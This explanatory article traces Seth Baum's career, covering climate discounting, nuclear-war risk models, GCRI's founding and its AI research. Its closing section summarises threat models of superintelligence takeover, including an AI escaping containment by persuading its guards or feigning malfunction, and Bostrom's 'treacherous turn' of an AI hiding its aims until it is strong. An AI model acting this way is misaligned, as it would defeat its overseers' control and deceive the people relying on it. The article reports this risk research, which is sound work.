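# Seth Baum: his path from optics and geography to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

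## Studies in optics, engineering and geography, to 2012

Seth Baum (born 1980) is an American researcher who studies global catastrophic risk, the risk of events, such as nuclear war, that could severely harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. In 2011 he co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank that he still directs in 2026. His use of "global catastrophic risk" is close to what many writers call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good they can, Baum (2015) explained that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm.

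According to Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he earned two B.S. degrees at the University of Rochester in 2003, one in optics and one in applied mathematics, and worked as a research assistant at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory the same year. He earned an M.S. in electrical engineering at Northeastern University in Boston in 2006. For his thesis, he improved the user and developer interfaces of a finite-difference time-domain code, a program that simulates electromagnetic waves by dividing space into a grid and computing the fields at every point in small time steps. By the end of 2007 he was a doctoral student in geography at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), where William Easterling supervised his Ph.D., which he received in 2012.

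Baum's own statements give the reasons for this change of field. Lifeboat Foundation's *Seth D. Baum, M.S*, a profile from his doctoral years on the website of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, presents him as an engineer by training who works between ethics, social science and natural science, mostly on climate change. According to the profile, he studies whatever topics seem most important, with whatever methods seem most helpful. Geography and Penn State suited him because both tolerated work across disciplines. In the 2015 forum session, Baum also recalled taking part in the online utilitarian community around 2006 and 2007 through his blog, Felicifia. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, which gives them a reason to choose problems by their size.

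### Discounting across time and space

The problem he chose was discounting, which means giving a cost or benefit less weight because it falls later. In the ordinary method an analyst picks a yearly discount rate *r* and converts a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years into its present value:

present value = *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

A benefit of 100 units in 50 years is worth about 61 units today at a discount rate of 1%, and about 14 at 4%. Damage from climate change stretches over centuries, so the choice of rate can decide whether a costly cut in emissions looks worthwhile.

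Economists quarrelled over which discount rate to use after the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern favoured a low rate, while William Nordhaus, an American economist, wanted rates that match how people behave in markets. According to Baum's Lifeboat profile, this controversy inspired his dissertation.

Both economists relied on the Ramsey model, which treats emission cuts as a way of saving for future consumption. In its standard form the discount rate for money has two parts:

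*r* = δ + η*g*

The first part, δ, is the welfare discount rate, which gives people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. The second part accounts for growing wealth. In it, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η, the elasticity, determines how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 1 and δ is zero, the discount rate is 2%, and the 100 units in 50 years are worth 37 today. If δ is 2% instead, the discount rate is 4% and they are worth 14.

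In *Ethics and Modeling*, Baum (2007) compared the two usual ways of setting δ and η. Stern's "prescriptive" approach values everyone's welfare equally and therefore sets δ at zero, while Nordhaus's "descriptive" approach matches both numbers to market observations. Baum reported that the prescriptive approach leads to carbon taxes about ten times higher. He thought the descriptive approach was seriously flawed. People in markets give up present benefits for later benefits to themselves, whereas emission cuts mostly help others. Society also values things other than human welfare, and neither future people nor animals can trade in today's markets.

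Baum also criticized the model, partly for how it treats regions. Many versions group together everyone alive at the same time, which hides the inequality between regions. Others separate the regions but apply "Negishi weights", which give less weight to the welfare of poorer regions so that the model will not recommend large transfers from rich to poor. He still saw some use in the results because both approaches recommended higher carbon taxes than governments then imposed. The longer essay behind this summary, *Beyond the Ramsey model for climate change assessments* (2007), won the economics and business section of a contest on climate ethics.

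Two years later, Baum made an argument less favourable to Stern's side. In *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates* (2009), he addressed a common defence of market rates, that they reflect society's views rather than the analyst's. He replied that the analyst must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and that each decision requires a value judgment. Market rates, for instance, follow a rule of one dollar, one vote. The prescriptive approach rests on the same kind of judgments, so Baum rejected the labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" as misleading. His argument weakens the claim that market rates are neutral or democratic, but it doesn't establish which rate to use, and economists have continued to disagree. In *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, Kelleher and Wagner describe proposals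 ranging from 1% a year to 5% or more, and note that newer methods from finance sometimes bring market-based rates down close to the ethical ones.

Baum's own contribution was to extend discounting from time to space, an idea he credited to Easterling, who pushed him to consider both. In *Space-Time Discounting in Climate Change Adaptation*, Baum and Easterling (2010) argued that the reasons for discounting across time also apply across space. Someone may care less about people who will live a century from now, and may also care less about people on another continent. Likewise, an extra dollar is worth less to future people if they are richer, and it is worth less today to a rich person in one place than to a poor person in another. A method that considers only time therefore omits the spatial reasons for discounting.

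They tested the theory on three cases of adaptation to climate change:

- **Crop payments.** Indemnity payments compensate farmers for losses from poor growing conditions. Using payments in the state of Delaware in 2007 and 2008, Baum and Easterling showed that an evaluation goes wrong if it treats every dollar alike, because a payment to a poor farmer generally raises welfare more than the same payment to a wealthy one. With η at 1, a dollar does four times as much good for a farmer who consumes $20,000 a year as for one who consumes $80,000.
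- **The Commonwealth.** This association then had 53 member countries with ties to the former British Empire, and it helped them adapt mainly through advocacy and training. Baum and Easterling attributed this partly to spatial discounting, since the association favours its members' welfare over that of outsiders.
- **Migration and conflict.** Climate change makes some regions worse to live in relative to others, and people move. Conflict can follow if migrants and hosts discount each other's welfare enough. It becomes less likely if each side benefits from the other, for example through labour.

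The Delaware case is the most convincing, because it involves a definite error and a way to correct it. The Commonwealth case is more ambiguous. Baum and Easterling themselves offered a second explanation, that the association's institutions make it better at helping its own members. Its borders also follow colonial history. Australia is a member but neighbouring Indonesia is not, so replacing years with kilometres in the formula could not capture the pattern. In the migration case the concept becomes very broad, because Baum and Easterling counted the changing value of regions as a form of space-time discounting. A term that covers indifference to strangers, differences in wealth and a shifting climate may explain none of them well.

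The article became part of the dissertation, which also included surveys of how people discount. In *Discounting across space and time in climate change assessment* (2012), Baum found a significant spatial component in people's discounting but accepted that discounting is an incomplete model of human values.

Baum holds that intrinsic value, the value something has for its own sake, counts equally at every time and place. On his website he directs newcomers to "Against the social discount rate", an essay by Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit. The distinction between money and welfare makes his research compatible with this view. Anyone who counts all welfare equally has to adjust dollars for wealth, as in Delaware. Baum treated the discounting of welfare itself as a fact about how people behave, not as advice to care less about distant people. An analyst needs to know that fact to predict cooperation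 or conflict.

### Catastrophic risk and extraterrestrials

Giving equal weight to all times changes which problems look important. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss of one million units 500 years from now counts as about 0.003 units today. Without discounting, it counts as the full million, and a disaster that permanently ends civilization outweighs almost any temporary harm.

Baum began studying catastrophic risks early in his doctorate. His Lifeboat profile lists the subject first among his research interests outside the dissertation and credits writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. In July 2008 he attended the Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Oxford. In *Updates*, a dated log on his website, he praised the meeting for bringing together researchers from different disciplines and wrote that he looked forward to staying involved. That October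 he published an opinion article calling for "integrative assessment" of catastrophic risks, and the journal *Risk Analysis* accepted his review of a book on the subject. Baum later made risk analysis his main professional field. Its members estimate how likely harms are, how severe they would be and what would reduce them.

Baum's first papers on humanity's long-term survival approached the subject through astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. In 2009 he and Jacob Haqq-Misra, a meteorologist at Penn State, proposed a "Sustainability Solution" to the Fermi paradox, which is that a simple calculation suggests intelligent life should be widespread in the galaxy, yet nobody has observed any. They suggested that exponential growth may be unsustainable for a civilization even at the scale of a galaxy. Fast-growing civilizations would then collapse, and slow-growing ones might exist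 without having reached Earth. In 2010 Baum published a paper on the ethics of meeting extraterrestrials and another on what astrobiology implies about humanity's prospects.

In the best-known paper in the series, *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman sorted possible encounters into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. They wanted to prepare readers for a wide range of outcomes, since most earlier writers had considered only a few. The beneficial scenarios include simply discovering that extraterrestrials exist and receiving advice on how to avoid catastrophe. In the neutral ones, extraterrestrials might hide from humans or be a nuisance. The harmful ones range from deliberate attack to accidents such as the spread of disease. The list of harms is the longest, but the three warned against concluding that harm is likely,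 and they estimated no probabilities.

The paper distinguishes between selfish extraterrestrials, who would value only their own civilization, and universalists, who would place equal value on whatever they cared about, wherever it occurred. The universalist view resembles Baum's own. Baum and colleagues argued that even universalists could be dangerous. If they valued civilizations as such and saw humanity expanding quickly and destroying other species, they might strike while humanity was still easy to destroy, to protect other civilizations. Greenhouse gases could reveal the expansion from far away because they change the light that Earth reflects and emits.

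This scenario made the paper briefly famous. By Baum's account, Haqq-Misra corrected a typo in the online preprint in August 2011, which moved it to the top of a list of recent papers, where a science journalist at *The Guardian* noticed it. The newspaper's sub-headline mistakenly called the paper a NASA report. Shawn Domagal-Goldman held a postdoctoral post at NASA, but the three had written the paper in their spare time. The error spread, and TheBlaze's *Is NASA Affiliated With a Study That Says Aliens Could Invade* (2011) collected headlines such as "NASA Warns of Alien Attack Scenario". Baum appeared on the Fox News programme *The O'Reilly Factor*, and the attention faded after about a week.

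Baum objected, fairly, that journalists had seized on one scenario among many, but the emphasis came partly from the paper itself. The *Guardian* story, which the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reprinted as *Aliens may destroy humanity to protect other civilisations* (2011), quotes the paper's advice that it would be "particularly important" to limit greenhouse gas emissions, because other planets could observe them. It is hard to know how much weight such advice deserves without any estimate of probability. Baum took up estimating probabilities in his later work on nuclear war and AI.

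### A survey of AI experts

Risk analysts often use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probability judgments when data are scarce. Baum, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel used it in March 2009 to question 21 participants at AGI-09, a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) gave an early account for a magazine. The academic version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

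Eleven of the 21 worked in academia, six of them as Ph.D. students, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones:

- passing the Turing test, that is, conversing well enough to pass for a human
- solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild
- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality
- exceeding human intelligence.

They gave a best guess for each milestone and dates at several levels of confidence, first assuming ordinary funding and then an extra $100 billion a year. Other questions covered technical approaches and possible harm.

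AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives the median answers for the Turing test: a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, though none expected superhuman AI to come first. Assuming extra funding moved their dates by only a few years. A typing error had reduced the sum to $1 billion in some copies. Several respondents thought that a large increase in funding would slow the field down, since researchers would turn to making money and administration.

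The survey asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open source project, the US military or a private company. Opinions varied widely. Four respondents put the probability above 60% in all three cases. Some worried mostly about the AI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

These figures are now of historical interest, and the people surveyed were not a representative sample of experts. AI Impacts notes that people who attend a conference on AGI are probably more optimistic than most about its arrival. Goertzel and colleagues thought the results broadly agreed with two earlier polls, but one of those fits poorly. In that poll, taken at a 2006 conference, 41% of researchers said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. The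 survey does show that specialists who took AGI seriously in 2009 also disagreed deeply about its dangers.

The dates experts forecast for human-level AI did not move steadily closer in the following decade. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which covers answers from 2012 and 2013, and 2060 among the machine learning researchers who answered *Forecasting AI Progress* in late 2019. The two polls defined human-level AI differently, and both are too old to show what experts expect in 2026.

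### Columbia

In the autumn of 2010 Baum began work at Columbia University's Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, which was in the psychology department, while keeping his place at Penn State. He and Easterling held a $121,000 subcontract on a National Science Foundation grant from 2010 to 2012. An announcement on a Columbia blog by cp2530 (2010), *Space-time discounting for climate change policy*, introduced him as a visiting scholar and doctoral candidate who would speak there on 23 September. His topics were the ethical theory of space-time discounting, survey research and climate policy.

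In September 2010, Baum announced that he would defend his dissertation on 25 October and hoped to graduate in December. He did not announce the final version until 24 April 2012, with the words "at long last". His CV lists his Columbia post as a graduate research assistantship and then a postdoctoral position, both between 2010 and 2012. Before completing the thesis, he also helped organize sessions on catastrophic risk at the Society for Risk Analysis meeting in December 2010 and launched GCRI.

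## Founding the institute and modelling nuclear war, 2010 to 2020

GCRI began with a conversation between Baum and Tony Barrett, a specialist in risk and policy analysis, at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main professional society. Baum was there for sessions he had helped organize. He writes in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the two launched the institute in 2011. That December, while still at Columbia, he wrote on his website that it would lead research, education and professional networking on global catastrophic risk.

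In the 2015 forum session, Baum said the founders had not joined an existing institute because they saw none that could work across all the risks with rigorous methods of risk analysis and risk management. This is their own judgment of their competitors, and it depends more on methods than on the range of risks covered, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University already worked on several risks at once. Baum acknowledged this in *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), notes by GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors.

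The institute started with little money. GCRI is legally a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity that accepts tax-deductible donations for projects without their own charitable status. The earliest GCRI funding in Baum's CV, which lists only selected grants, is a donation of $8,400 in 2011 and 2012 from a donor named Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. Between 2013 and 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security gave four grants totalling $185,000. Three paid for research on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, and the fourth for a study of authentication failures in computer systems. In March 2015 Baum was still the only full-time employee, and GCRI had no office. Other people worked part-time for pay, volunteered, or took part through their jobs elsewhere.

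### Integrated assessment

GCRI's original mission was to mobilize other people's expertise, so Baum and Barrett put much of their effort into building a community of researchers. Their early projects also included a crowdfunding campaign for treaties on dangerous technologies, a survey of social science services on climate change and a series of online lectures. In *February Newsletter*, Baum (2015) wrote that the community building had succeeded but the research had gone further, and that GCRI would increasingly concentrate on its own studies. When a forum user asked him a few weeks later about his biggest mistake, Baum named the "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects" of the early years.

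The new core was integrated assessment, GCRI's term for studying all the global catastrophic risks together to find the best ways to reduce them. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed the aims in *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, its announcement of a talk there. Baum and his colleagues wanted to estimate the total risk, identify its most worrying parts and compare ways of reducing it. They planned to combine numerical models with qualitative reasoning, and to consult the people who could act on the results.

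Baum studied the risks together because they affect one another and because a remedy for one can increase another. In a 2013 paper, for example, he and two colleagues examined how one catastrophe could cause a second by interrupting a programme to cool the Earth with particles in the stratosphere. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but a programme to develop them might make violent conflict more likely.

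His other reason was that people choose between actions, not between risks. A small risk may deserve attention if someone can reduce it cheaply, and an astronomer may do more good by working on asteroids than by moving to a larger problem. Baum therefore avoided ranking the risks. Barrett extended this reasoning to research. His paper *Value of Global Catastrophic Risk (GCR) Information* (2017) presents a way to calculate a study's value by estimating how much it would improve the choice between risk-reducing measures. He illustrated the method with asteroids, comets and nuclear war.

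Baum described an informal division of labour with the Oxford institute, which he considered more philosophical. Its researchers would develop fundamental theory, and GCRI would make the ideas more practical. He thought GCRI had more in common with CSER, whose first postdoctoral researchers were due to arrive later in 2015. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, had just written a report on twelve global risks with Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation. Baum, who contributed a little to it, said GCRI's assessment would pay much more attention to ways of reducing the risks.

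The plan needed more money than GCRI had. Baum thought that up to about $1 million a year would suit the project, but most institutional funders supported work on only one risk at a time, so he assembled the assessment from pieces of other projects. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) sets out the approach. In *Publications*, the list on his website, Baum describes that paper as the concept and "initial work", and the list includes no completed assessment of all the risks. The most developed piece was the study of nuclear war.

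### How a false alarm could start a war

An inadvertent nuclear war begins when one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the yearly probability of such a war between the United States and Russia.

Both countries watch for missiles with satellites, which detect hot exhaust gases, and with radar, which detects missiles in flight. Weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time have all caused false alarms. The US procedure for handling an alarm has three steps:

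1. One type of sensor indicates a possible attack. Officers hold a *missile display conference* and investigate.
2. If another type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, they hold a *threat assessment conference*.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a *missile attack conference* and brief the president and the secretary of defense. The leaders must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response.

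Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's procedure works in roughly the same way and that both countries demand less evidence during a crisis. A warning from one type of sensor could then reach the leaders if officers failed to explain it in time.

To turn these steps into a probability, they used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into the combinations of earlier events that would cause it. Engineers use the method to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. In this tree, inadvertent war is at the top, and two kinds of gate connect it to its causes. An OR gate joins alternative causes, so the analyst adds their yearly rates. An AND gate joins conditions that must all be present, so the analyst multiplies the rate of an event by the probability of each condition. The yearly rate of war is then

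*x* = sum over all routes of (rate of the alarm × probability of each further condition)

and the probability of at least one war in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*). The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random and independently. The routes include ordinary false alarms in calm periods, ordinary false alarms in a crisis, and a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

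Most of the alarm data came from the United States between 1977 and 1983. Display conferences numbered between 43 and 255 a year. There were two threat assessment conferences a year in three of the seven years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues chose 2% as the most likely yearly probability of a crisis and 6% as the maximum. The 2% figure corresponds to counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only crisis in 50 years.

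### One branch of the tree

An ordinary false alarm in a calm period is the simplest route to calculate. The version below uses averages in place of the full range of values in the model:

- **Alarms.** Six threat assessment conferences in seven years make 0.86 a year. If Russia has the same rate, the two countries together have about 1.7 a year.
- **Promotion to an attack conference.** At that rate there would have been about 63 such alarms between 1975 and 2012, the 37 years for which the paper treats the warning systems as essentially unchanged. For something that has not happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues used a formula that gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2). With *n* at 63, this is 1/65, or about 0.015.
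- **Launch.** They knew of one occasion when a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to such a warning. In 1995 the launch of a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to Russian operators like a possible submarine missile, and the leadership decided not to respond. With *n* at 1, the average probability of a launch is 1/3.

Multiplying 1.7 by 0.015 and by 1/3 gives a rate of about 0.009, or slightly less than one war per century.

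The launch probability is the weakest part of this calculation. In *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues represent this unknown probability, *p*, with the curve 2(1 − *p*), which makes low values more likely than high ones but still averages one third. That average comes almost entirely from a statistical convention for handling ignorance, because one case is too little evidence of how leaders would behave. The researchers had no cases from a crisis, so for that situation they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

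The promotion figure has a similar problem, because the formula counts no past promotions, although the Norwegian case was roughly one. Counting it would double the result of this simplified branch. The number of alarms barely changes the result. If alarms were half as common, there would be half as much evidence that officers dismiss them, so the estimated chance of promotion would almost double. Barrett and colleagues noticed the same effect in the full model, where fewer false alarms reduced the estimated risk by less than one might expect.

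### The estimate and what drives it

For the full estimate, they ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain value at random from its range. The average probability of inadvertent war was 0.02 a year and the median was 0.009. The 90% range was 0.0002 to 0.07, or about one war in 5,000 years to one in 14. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median fell to 0.003 and the range was 0.00001 to 0.05.

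In the main version of the model, crises accounted for about half of the average risk, even though the two countries were in crisis only a tiny fraction of the time. Terrorism contributed little. The most influential uncertainties were the number of threat assessment conferences, the probability that leaders would launch, the time available for a decision, and whether the apparent attack came from land or a submarine.

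Decision time matters because officers need a few minutes to explain an alarm. If they need *y* minutes on average and leaders can wait *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained when leaders must decide is e^(−*w*/*y*). For an apparent attack on Russia by land-based missiles during a crisis, the most likely values in the paper are 3.5 minutes for *y* and 16 for *w*, which leaves about 1% of alarms unexplained. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave practically no time, so almost every alarm would go unexplained.

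Barrett and colleagues used the model to test two precautions that other researchers had suggested. One was to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast. The other was to take nuclear forces off alert half of the time, without letting the other side know when. The median yearly probabilities were as follows:

| Precaution | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
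| Submarines kept far away | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Lower alert half of the time | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

These comparisons are more useful than the overall probability, but they also depend on the assumptions. In the model, a country on lowered alert never launches in response to a false alarm, so halving the time on alert halves the risk. Barrett and colleagues warned that each precaution could create new dangers. A country that trusted the submarine agreement might be more exposed to a surprise attack, and one that learned to detect the other's alert level might be tempted to strike.

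Thirty-seven years without an inadvertent war would count strongly against a yearly probability above 0.08, but very little of the estimated range lies above that figure. The alarm data were three decades old, and nearly all of them came from one country. Barrett and colleagues expected some of their inputs to be too high, but the total could also be too low because they had left out some routes to war. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular numbers. In his 2013 conversation with GiveWell, Baum said the wide range showed the limits of even a detailed study.

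### Vienna and the wider model of 2018

In December 2014, Baum spoke about the risk of nuclear war at a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. According to *January Newsletter* (Baum, 2015), the audience of 1,000 included representatives of 158 governments. He told them that the average person is more likely to die from nuclear war than from a car crash.

The comparison multiplies a small probability by a large number of deaths. If a war that would kill 200 million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, it causes an average of two million deaths a year, more than road crashes do. At the bottom of the 2013 range, the average for the same war would be only 40,000. The claim is therefore plausible, but GCRI's model did not establish it.

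Two months later, on 26 February 2015, Baum announced that he had posted a correction to the text of the speech. He admitted that, "to my embarrassment", he had given the wrong numbers for his own research on inadvertent war. The announcement did not repeat the figures.

The 2013 study covered only one way for a nuclear war to begin and two countries. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covers 14 scenarios. These differ, for instance, in whether a country deliberately strikes first, whether a conventional war or a crisis precedes the nuclear attack, and whether a false alarm is involved. The three also collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war and sorted them by scenario. They explained in a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from powerful technologies, that the incidents give at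 least some indication of how likely each type of scenario is.

The collection helps most with the early steps of each scenario because it can show how often crises and false alarms occur. All 60 incidents ended without nuclear war, so analysts still have to judge how close each one came. The launch probability posed the same problem in 2013. James Scouras, a specialist in nuclear risk, concluded in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) that both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war remain highly uncertain.

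In *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum accepted that the risk is difficult to analyse but argued that governments need estimates anyway. Decisions about disarmament or alert levels usually reduce one risk while increasing another, and governments have to make them whether or not they estimate the effects. Lowering alert levels, for example, makes a mistaken launch less likely but may weaken deterrence, the use of threatened retaliation to discourage an attack.

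### The dispute over winter-safe deterrence

Baum's most controversial work on nuclear weapons concerned their consequences. In a nuclear war, smoke from many burning cities could block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests worldwide. This effect, called nuclear winter, could kill people in countries far from the fighting and in the attacker's own country.

In a 2015 paper in *Contemporary Security Policy*, Baum estimated that the world could keep about 50 nuclear weapons without risking nuclear winter. He expected countries with large arsenals to resist such deep cuts as long as they wanted deterrence, so he asked which other weapons could provide it without endangering civilization, an approach he called "winter-safe deterrence". His tentative list of the most promising candidates included non-contagious biological weapons and some special types of nuclear weapon.

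The dispute began on 9 March 2015, when Baum summarized the paper in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear and other global dangers. Most critics focused on biological weapons, which an international treaty prohibits. A post on the blog Arms Control Law attacked him for proposing them despite the treaty. The treaty's fortieth anniversary on 26 March made matters worse. Baum later said he would have phrased things differently had he known about the anniversary.

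Other critics questioned whether the proposal would work. Koblentz (2015), in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, objected to its legal and moral implications, including the danger of a biological arms race, but mainly criticized its strategic logic. The medical historian Martin Furmanski (2015) also doubted that biological weapons could deter. Deterrence depends on an opponent believing the threat, and Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later tests had made the power of nuclear weapons obvious.

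Brett Edwards, a critic of Baum's paper, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence* (2015) that the first responses on Twitter could easily mislead people about what the paper advocated. Baum was looking for a less dangerous form of deterrence, and he said that ideally countries would not threaten mass destruction at all.

Baum conceded the main point in *Debate Page*, his record of the dispute, writing that the critics had changed his mind and that biological weapons were "not so promising after all". He continued to ask which weapons would be least bad while countries insist on deterrence. He also complained about the tone of the early reactions and argued that harsh treatment would push researchers towards safer, less original ideas. In *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk*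 (2015), his reply to a symposium in the journal, he welcomed the criticism as useful for refining the concept.

Baum's concession doesn't affect the case for smaller arsenals, since the danger of nuclear winter doesn't depend on what would replace the weapons. But it weakens his claim to have found a practical route to disarmament, because without a convincing substitute, countries that rely on nuclear deterrence have the same reasons to keep their arsenals. The paper was still one of five articles shortlisted for the journal's annual prize in 2016.

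### The exchange with Beard, Rowe and Fox

In 2020, Baum returned to the value of probability estimates in an exchange with SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox in the journal *Futures*. The three had reviewed methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, from individual opinions to detailed models, and concluded that no single method is best for every purpose. Their main complaint was that people in the field often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better estimates are possible.

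Baum broadly accepted the review but emphasized, in a summary of his reply, that the best methods "are also the most difficult to implement". He also argued that only some decisions require a probability, and that analysts should start with the decision they want to inform. His own work on nuclear war fits this argument. The 2013 model took a great deal of effort and still left a 350-fold range, yet someone who wants to give leaders more time to identify a false alarm can support keeping submarines at a distance without knowing where in that range the true probability lies. The probability matters more when that precaution creates a competing risk, or when a funder must choose between work on nuclear war and work on pandemics.

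Beard, Rowe and Fox responded to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment*, which CSER lists among its research papers. They agreed with much of what he had written but thought researchers could still make some easy improvements in how they choose and apply methods. They also stressed that a probability can mean different things in different contexts, so anyone who quotes one should explain where it came from and what it was meant to inform.

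## Research on artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2022

GCRI had struggled to find funders for studying all catastrophic risks together, but several were willing to pay for research on AI. In 2015 Baum and Barrett received $100,000 through the Future of Life Institute to evaluate safe ways of developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans across most tasks. Baum's CV also lists Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as sources of the money.

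The Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation became the main funder of this work. It gave $15,000 in 2017 for a study of the geopolitics of AI and $60,000 in 2018 for interviews with AGI developers. It then funded GCRI's yearly AI projects with $250,000 in each of 2018 and 2019 and $200,000 in each of 2021 and 2022. These four grants total $900,000, almost five times what the Department of Homeland Security had provided. GCRI's core team was largest in 2021 and 2022, when it had five people.

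Baum and Barrett studied AI with the methods they had already used on nuclear war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page calls this "importing insights from other fields".

### A fault tree for superintelligence

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016; published in a journal in 2017), Barrett and Baum presented ASI-PATH, a fault tree model of one kind of disaster. In this scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Each version creates a more intelligent one, in a process called takeoff, until one is a superintelligence. It gains enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction.

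In the tree, six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains decisive power over humanity.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Removing any one of the six prevents this catastrophe, so Barrett and Baum looked for safeguards at several points. Review boards could stop dangerous projects before anyone builds a seed AI, much as US health officials review risky biomedical research before funding it. But a board in one country may have no authority over projects elsewhere and could miss secret ones.

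Developers might help contain an AI by disconnecting it from the outside world or allowing it only to answer questions. Another AI might also hold it in check. A superintelligence could still escape, for instance by persuading its guards to release it or pretending to malfunction. The model includes no safeguard for the sixth condition, and Nick Bostrom had argued that nobody could deter an AI with that much power.

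The speed of takeoff also matters, because people would have time to intervene only if it were slow. A seed AI built early would probably improve more slowly because it would run on weaker hardware. That would make it easier to contain, but its designers would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe.

Barrett and Baum were least certain about the AI's goals. Some researchers wanted mathematical proof before launch that an AI's goals would be safe. Others preferred to train the AI as it developed, somewhat as parents raise a child. Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI. They didn't know whether one would be enough or all four were needed, so they marked the connection in the diagram "AND/OR?".

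If each of the four measures fails half of the time, independently of the others, the whole effort fails about 6% of the time when one working measure is enough and about 94% of the time when all four have to work.

ASI-PATH can show where a safeguard would act and which unknowns matter most. Barrett and Baum treated each condition as true or false and assigned no probabilities, so the model can't show how likely a catastrophe is or which safeguard would reduce the risk most. It also leaves out AI that causes a catastrophe without improving itself.

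### Numbers from a disagreement

A year later, in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy tried to put numbers into the tree, using the published arguments of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had worked with Baum on the 2009 survey of AI experts.

Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and reveals its real aims once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel replied that lies are hard to keep up, so an AI would show its bad values before it learned to hide them. They also disagreed about how hard it is to teach an AI human values. Bostrom thought it would be far easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand. Goertzel thought teaching values would be difficult but not extraordinarily so, since AI systems were learning increasingly complex things.

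Their last disagreement was about whether an AI would keep its goals. Bostrom expected it to protect them, because a future version with different goals would not carry out the present ones. Goertzel thought superintelligent minds might converge on universal values, though he accepted that humans might not like those values.

Baum and colleagues translated each position into a probability and then decided how much weight to give to Bostrom's side, with the rest going to Goertzel's:

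| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

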